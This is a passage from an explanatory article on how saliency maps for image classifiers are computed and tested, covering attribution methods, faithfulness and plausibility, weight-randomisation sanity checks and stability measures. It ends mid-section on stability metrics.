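# The reliability of saliency maps for image classifiers, and ways of guiding them to relevant image regions

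## What is a saliency map, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or patch of an image, that records how much each part mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Software usually shows it as a heatmap over the image. It is also called an attribution map, and any procedure that computes one from a model and an image is called an attribution method. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and specialists can use them to check individual decisions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, for example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edge and negative inside, which suggested that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries.

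The many attribution methods can produce quite different maps for the same picture, in large part because they measure different things.

### Scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function that assigns a label to a picture. Its input x is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The classifier computes a number called the class score for every possible label, or class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step often converts the scores into probabilities, but many attribution methods use the raw score because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. Let f(x) be the score of the class being explained.

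Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Suppose brightening one pixel very slightly raises the class score by three times as much. The partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is then 3. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, one for each input value. Backpropagation, an algorithm also used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single pass from the output back to the image.

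### Maps from the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient itself as a map. They started from a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. Each pixel has three of them, one per colour, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

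pixel score = max over the three colours of |∂f/∂xᵢ|

This plain gradient shows which pixels would change the class score most if they were altered slightly, but not how much each pixel contributes to the current score.

Gradient times input is a first attempt at that other quantity:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear classifier, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what input i adds to the total. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly compares the image with one of all zeros. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that, as a result, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted if zero encodes black, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication also copies sharp edges from the photograph into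 the map, whether or not the gradient had edges there.

Both formulas use the gradient at one point only, and a class score can level off. Once a network has enough evidence for a class, more of the same evidence may change nothing, and the gradient drops to zero. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the comparison explicit and follows the score the whole way. The user chooses a baseline x′, a picture that stands for the absence of evidence (usually a black one), and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual picture:

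IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the map divides the rise in the score among the pixels. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and the inventors found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%.

SmoothGrad deals with a different defect. Plain gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle comes from meaningless small-scale jumps in the derivative. Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture n times, compute a map M for each noisy copy and average the results:

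SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of a picture, so the result describes the classifier's sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the picture instead of at one point. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible change beyond 50 copies.

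Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU blocks the signal if its own input was negative when the picture went through the network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a further condition:

signal passed down = signal from above, if that signal and the ReLU's input are both positive; otherwise 0

The map produced by guided backpropagation is not a true gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if some path leads from it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. The map therefore shows pixels that supply evidence for a feature at every stage, and it can miss pixels that count against the class. It tends to be very crisp, which is part of its appeal.

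### Maps from the inner layers

In a convolutional network each layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurred. The last of these layers still keeps track of position, while its filters already respond to things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, builds its map there. It first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, the average of the class score's derivatives over all positions in the grid, and then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

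αₖ = average over positions (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The resulting map shows where the last layer detected features that raise the score for this class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the one for "dog" covers the dog. The map is coarse, however. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, it has only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the picture.

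Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the whole score f(x) to the output unit as its "relevance" and pass it down layer by layer. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ gives each unit i beneath it a share in proportion to what i fed into it:

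Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Each lower unit then adds up the shares it receives, and the pixels' totals form the map. The shares become very large when zⱼ is close to zero, so a common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator (or subtracts it, if zⱼ is negative). The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and ε absorb. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that many ways of sharing satisfy this conservation rule, and that some of them make no sense as explanations. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, without the numerical safeguards, the original rules give the same map as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

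Transformers, the other main design for image classifiers, cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence of tokens. An extra token, the class token, collects information for the final decision. In each layer an attention matrix A records the proportions in which every token draws on every other. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised attention rollout to trace these proportions back to the input. They average A over the layer's parallel attention heads, mix it with the identity matrix I, because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiply the layers together:

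Â(l) = 0.5 × A(l) + 0.5 × I

rollout = Â(L) × … × Â(2) × Â(1)

The class token's row of the product gives one score per patch, an estimate of how much of that patch reached the class token through attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the map is the same whichever class scores highest, so it cannot show why the model preferred "cat" to "dog". The calculation also leaves out every part of the transformer except attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention and does not claim that it traces the network's internal states exactly.

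The original evidence for rollout came from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the final layer, the rank correlation with those measurements was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. On a sentiment classifier, where they measured importance with gradients instead, rollout's correlation was only slightly higher than raw attention's, at 0.13 compared with 0.09.

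### Maps from altered images

Another family of methods needs no access to the inside of the network. These methods change the picture and record what happens to the score. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over the picture and measured the classifier's output at every position:

patch score = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

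A saliency map can show how much the probability of a class falls when one region of the image is covered and the rest is left unchanged. In one picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball".

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many regions at once. It multiplies the picture by N random masks m, each of which keeps any given pixel with probability p, and weights every mask by the score that the masked picture receives:

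pixel score = (1 / (N × p)) × Σ f(x masked by m) × m(pixel)

This is, in effect, the average class score of those masked pictures in which the pixel remained visible.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also switches parts of the picture off at random, usually larger segments, and then fits a linear formula to the scores. Let zᵢ be 1 if segment i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME looks for the coefficients φ in

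g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

that make the weighted sum of π(z) × (f(x masked by z) − g(z))² as small as possible, where the weight π(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. The coefficients become the map, and they describe the best linear imitation of the classifier around this picture. Sundararajan and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the altered pictures leave the region where the score is flat.

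SHAP takes its rule from a problem in game theory: how to divide a joint payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the class score when only the features in the set S are present and reference values replace the rest. The Shapley value of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of (|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S plus i) − v(S))

If we add the features one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the score when we add feature i. Calculating this exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The common shortcut, KernelSHAP, approximates the Shapley values by fitting the same kind of linear formula as LIME, with weights that would give the exact values if it tried every mask.

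### One function, several answers

Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network to show what happens when a score levels off. It has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. It is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

At (1, 1) the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so a small change to either input has no effect on the output. Both partial derivatives are therefore 0, and so are their products with the inputs. Occlusion also gives 0 for x₁, because setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at f(0, 1) = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. By symmetry, it gives 0 for x₂ too. Integrated Gradients integrates the derivatives along the line (α, α) from the baseline. Both derivatives are 1 while α is below ½ and 0 after that, so the integral is ½ for each input. The two values add up to 1, which is the full rise in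 the output. The other methods that apply to such a small network can be computed from their formulas in the same way.

| Method | Score of each input at (1, 1) | What the score measures here |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | effect of a tiny change |
| Gradient times input | 0 | that effect, scaled by the input |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | about 0.0002 | average effect of a tiny change nearby |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | unbroken positive evidence |
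| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | share of the output; the bias absorbs it all |
| Occlusion of one input | 0 | loss when this input alone goes |
| LIME, all four masks weighted equally | 0.5 | slope of the best linear imitation |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | share of the rise from the baseline |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | average gain when this input arrives |
| RISE | 1 | average output while this input is present |

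All of these numbers are correct. A tiny change to x₁ has no effect, and x₁ alone can be removed because x₂ suffices. Together, the two inputs raised the output from 0 to 1, and keeping either one preserves the full output. LIME's value also depends on its settings, falling from 0.5 towards 0 as the fit gives less weight to the picture with both inputs removed. Similarly, if a classifier needs only one headlight to recognise a car, an occlusion map of a photograph that shows two could give both headlights low scores. Calling a pixel "important" is therefore incomplete without specifying the change to the picture or the comparison picture. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them along with the map.

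### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Three properties of a map are easily confused. The first is faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, and it is how well the map reflects what the model actually uses. As the example above shows, whether a map is faithful depends on what "uses" means. The gradient at (1, 1) is a perfectly faithful record of the model's sensitivity but is useless for showing what produced the output.

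Plausibility is how well the map agrees with the region a person would call relevant. Researchers usually measure it against a region annotation, which is a box or outline that marks the relevant part of the picture.

Stability is how little the map changes under small changes to the picture that leave the prediction the same. Papers often call it the robustness of explanations. One strict version, which Sarpong and Commey list among their axioms, requires a constant L such that for any two pictures x and y

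‖map(x) − map(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

Plain gradients fail this requirement in practice. Smilkov and colleagues added a noise pattern to a photograph in gradually increasing amounts, all too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

A map can be faithful, plausible or stable without being either of the other two. Suppose the inputs of the small function are the brightness of two patches of snow, and its output is the score for "wolf". The gradient for each patch is 1 at (0.49, 0.49) and 0 at (0.51, 0.51), although the score only rises from 0.98 to 1. The two maps are faithful because they correctly show the model's sensitivity, but they are completely different for nearly identical inputs, and neither marks the animal. A program that ignores the classifier could instead find the animal with a separate detector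 and colour either its head or its tail at random. Its maps would be plausible because they always mark the animal, but they would contain no information about the classifier and could differ between two nearly identical photographs. Stability alone is the easiest to achieve, since a program that colours the top left corner of every picture is perfectly stable.

In practice, a faithful map can look wrong when a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a classifier that told wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background. Selvaraju and colleagues produced a similar case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. It did well on further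 pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps were implausible, since people would be unlikely to judge someone's job by their hair, but they appear to have been faithful. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Anyone who rejected the maps because they looked wrong would have missed this evidence of a shortcut. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, keeping the total the same, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

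The opposite failure is harder to notice because the map looks convincing. Guided Backpropagation draws fine outlines of the animals in a photograph, but Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps for "cat" and for "dog" almost identical. The outlines can hardly explain why the model chose one class over the other. Randomisation tests check for the same problem by scrambling a model's weights and seeing whether the map changes.

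Much of the early evidence for attribution methods concerned plausibility, even where the aim was to explain the model. Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on 200 random images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would have been rated poorly by that standard. They said they judged by eye because no ground truth existed.

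### Why a trained network comes with no correct map

The data that train a classifier pair each picture with a label, such as "wolf", but contain nothing about which pixels the network should use or will come to use. Training then adjusts millions of weights until the network predicts the labels correctly, and it produces no record of why the network chooses a label. A region annotation doesn't show which pixels the network uses either, because it only marks where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would be wrong.

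The network's output does not determine a unique saliency map either. Wang and colleagues note that there are as many unknown scores as input features, but only one prediction to constrain them. Completeness supplies a single equation, which infinitely many maps satisfy. Even when the function is fully known, the scores can depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both answers are valid for the baseline used.

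One way to check a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the score falls. Deletion and insertion tests are based on this idea. However, an image with pixels removed looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished the effects of damaged images, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

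Some researchers use one kind of saliency map as the standard for judging others. Selvaraju and colleagues measured the faithfulness of several methods by comparing their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, so Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion somewhat better, but neither agrees with it closely. This kind of comparison also inherits what occlusion misses, so a method that correctly credited both headlights of the car would score lower.

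Sundararajan and colleagues therefore relied on axioms rather than tests. These axioms are general requirements that any sensible method should meet. Sensitivity requires that if the picture and the baseline differ in a single input and the outputs differ, that input gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this wherever the network's output has levelled off. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. They show that layer-wise relevance propagation can violate this. Under a few further conditions, Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike.

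Axioms rule out some methods but don't identify a single correct map. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, and the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients concedes that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

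There is a correct saliency map only when someone already knows what the model computes and has chosen a baseline image to compare the input against. For a linear classifier with an all-zero baseline, input i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ to the class score, where wᵢ is its weight and xᵢ is its value. Researchers can create other such cases by putting a single cue in artificial images and confirming that the trained network depends on it.

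## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

A simpler check is possible even when nobody knows the correct map. Two networks with the same layout but different weights compute different functions, so a method that explains the network should usually give them different maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The model parameter randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and the data randomisation test retrains the network on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either case can't help anyone find out what the network has learned.

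### Random weights

The researchers began with a trained network and its map for one picture. They replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left, a procedure they call cascading randomisation. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

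Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the photographs of the ImageNet collection, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also trained smaller networks, some convolutional and some fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). Three kinds of measure showed how closely each new map resembled the original:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is about 0 for unrelated orders. The researchers computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values.
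- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.
- The HOG measure summarises the directions of the edges in each part of a map (a "histogram of gradients") and correlates the two summaries.

To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average scores were all within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score indicates a real resemblance.

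The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the learned weights were replaced with random ones. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, barely changed even when the whole network was random. For one network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a random network.

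### Shuffled labels

For the data randomisation test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Networks can memorise even shuffled labels, and the researchers trained each network until it classified more than 95% of the training pictures correctly. Its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

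Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only one of these Guided Backpropagation maps could easily have thought the network could recognise digits.

### Why a random network can still outline the object

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a trained model. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges in a photograph of a bird mostly outline the bird, so a viewer who expects the bird to matter is likely to accept the outline as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

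The researchers derived the effect for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The derivative for pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ, with k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 wherever the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an even area of the picture, the nine units around a pixel are usually all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. Near an edge some are on and some are off, and the value differs. A filter with random weights therefore draws outlines as well. The researchers suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks, and it can't be the whole story there, because the plain gradient passed the tests.

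In the Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Integrated Gradients can show the outline of a picture even when the network has been randomised. With a black baseline, the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the picture itself. Black pixels therefore score zero in any network. In a randomised network the averaged gradient is effectively noise, so bright pixels get large scores with random signs. A heatmap of absolute values hides the signs, which leaves the outline visible.

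An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), concluded that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result for Integrated Gradients to the workshop paper's use of absolute values and its inclusion of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. These pixels are zero in both maps, which inflates the rank correlation between them. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are replaced with zeros in the same places.

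When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining resemblance came from the picture itself. With the signs restored, the correlation was zero. They didn't claim that these results make Integrated Gradients trustworthy.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the fuller version of the workshop paper, reports the correlation both ways and warns that judging maps by eye can be misleading. The scores depend on the weights, but the heatmap people look at may not show this.

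### The choice of similarity measure

Grad-CAM's pass already depended on the measure used to compare maps. On Inception v3, by SSIM, its maps were among those that changed least, along with Guided Backpropagation's. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a sharper disagreement between measures. Randomizing the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of the network VGG-16 gave maps from a method called SplitLRP that had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. The method therefore ignores those layers according to the first two measures but clearly responds to them according to SSIM.

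SSIM has a weakness of its own, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, derived from its formula. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the scores within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the scores are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A method that outputs random speckle therefore gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, and this flatters them in the comparison with smoother methods.

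### The order of the layers

Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing the layers from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. The network then computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the network can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give the lake's surface a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

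The researchers saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised the weights above layer 12. The relevance propagation maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not the water or the grass. The researchers also proved that strong signals from lower layers tend to persist through layers with random weights. By their theorem, if the activations in one group of units are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

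Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. After the researchers randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, a network built around such connections, its class scores still correlated with the originals. A large change in the map would have been wrong because the network had changed so little.

Binder and colleagues agree that scrambling the weights should change the map. They argue that this randomisation test can show whether the map changes, but that the size of the change shouldn't be used to rank methods. For example, in their own rankings, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient in the randomisation test but much better in a test that covers parts of the picture, although that kind of test has its own faults.

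### The choice of task

An MNIST image contains only a digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a trained network and a random one may therefore both respond mainly to the digit. Even a correct method would then produce similar maps for the two networks. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image.

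In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Each reached 99% accuracy. In a third task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

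Guided Backpropagation now produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. Its map for the network trained on pairs marked only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps rather than a similarity score, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. They don't show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs, where Selvaraju and colleagues found that it gave almost the same map for "cat" and "dog". Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too easy to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

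### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first measured how much the order of randomising layers matters. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as they randomised one layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom. But the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, but its maps changed clearly under bottom-up randomisation.

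They then proposed two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. It does this before and after randomising the weights, then compares the two averages. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, which is consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Averaging also removes noise that users of the unsmoothed maps would see.

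The efficient version needs no similarity measure and no order of layers. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation:

(ξ of the random network's map − ξ of the trained network's map) / ξ of the trained network's map

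Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered when the network does. But the entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from the bird to the sky, the result would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed.

Under the efficient version of the test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, which reverses the original finding. No method ranked first on all the networks and datasets. Completely random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but not always last. The new versions generally did better than the old one in the researchers' own reliability checks, though often by small margins. The rankings remain unsettled, but every method they tested passed on a yes-or-no basis because its maps changed to some degree.

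### Tests on transformers

Recent papers often include the weight test as a brief check on a new method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the attention layers of a small transformer from the top block down and reports that this destroyed the maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) does much the same with the larger ViT-B/16 and finds that the maps "change visibly". Both present example heatmaps as the evidence, although the original study warned against judging maps by eye.

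*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results for many methods on 565 photographs. The table shows how similar each method's maps were for a trained network and a randomised copy. Zero means no resemblance, and the rank correlations use absolute values.

| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank correlation | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
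| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

LIME and KernelSHAP have the highest HOG values because they divide the image into segments before running the network. The segments follow the edges in the image, so those edges appear in every map they produce. The randomisation of ViT-B/16 was also incomplete, because it did not change the weights that turn each token into queries, keys and values. Attention rollout uses only the attention matrices, which are computed from the queries and keys, so a full randomisation might have changed its maps more.

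The paper's own method, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, kept a rank correlation of 0.45 on ViT-B/16 after randomisation, the highest of any method. To find out why, the researchers treated the method's backward calculation as a set of paths from the output to the pixels and measured how much randomisation changed the paths' probabilities. These changed about as much as they differ between two unrelated random networks, and the resemblance appeared only when the calculation was reduced to a map. The researchers say the map still fails, since users see the map and not the paths.

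Cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists, can also make unrelated maps look alike. Smooth maps without negative scores easily get a high cosine: if all the scores in two unrelated maps lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine is above 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a small transformer for medical images, reports a cosine of 0.963 between the model's built-in maps before and after full randomisation. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The check used only four pictures from each dataset, but cosine similarity has this weakness whatever the sample.

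### What passing shows

A map that passes both tests depends on the network's weights, but it may not correctly describe what the network does with the picture. For example, a program could use the weights only as the starting number for a random-number generator and then fill the map with noise. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests without explaining anything. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

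Some papers draw a stronger conclusion from this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its maps before and after randomising its model, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees", but the noise program's maps would also have low similarity.

A map that depends on the learned weights doesn't necessarily highlight the relevant parts of an image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks on three sets of images with the relevant regions outlined. Pretraining on other images made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them match the outlined regions better.

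## How much does a map change when the image barely changes?

Unlike the randomisation tests, which change the network, stability tests change only the image, usually by so little that a person would hardly notice. If the prediction stays the same, most users would expect the map to stay much the same too.

### Measuring the change

Some measures look for the worst change near a picture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, estimate a local version of the Lipschitz constant L. They see no reason why very different pictures should have similar maps, so they only compare a picture x with neighbours y inside a small radius ε:

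L(x) = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖map(y) − map(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

When inputs can't meaningfully change by tiny continuous amounts, as with categorical data, they take the maximum over the real test examples inside the radius. No value of L is right for every purpose, so they use L only to compare methods.

Max-sensitivity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, leaves out the division:

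max-sensitivity(x) = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖map(y) − map(x)‖

Researchers can estimate the worst case by trying random nearby images, though the true value may be larger. Both measures also depend on the scale of the map. Doubling every score doubles the result, so a fair comparison between methods has to put their maps on the same scale first.

Other measures compare two given maps, A and B. Rank correlation and SSIM are familiar from the randomisation tests. Rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the pixels' ranks in A and in B, and the full formula for SSIM also compares the mean scores μ in each window (c₁ and c₂ are small constants):

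SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scoring pixels of each map, the sets T_A and T_B. Some papers report the share in common, |T_A ∩ T_B| / k. Others report the Jaccard index, |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|, which is lower when the sets partly overlap. If half of the top pixels match, the share is 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 0.33.

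A function of two inputs shows how much these measures can disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

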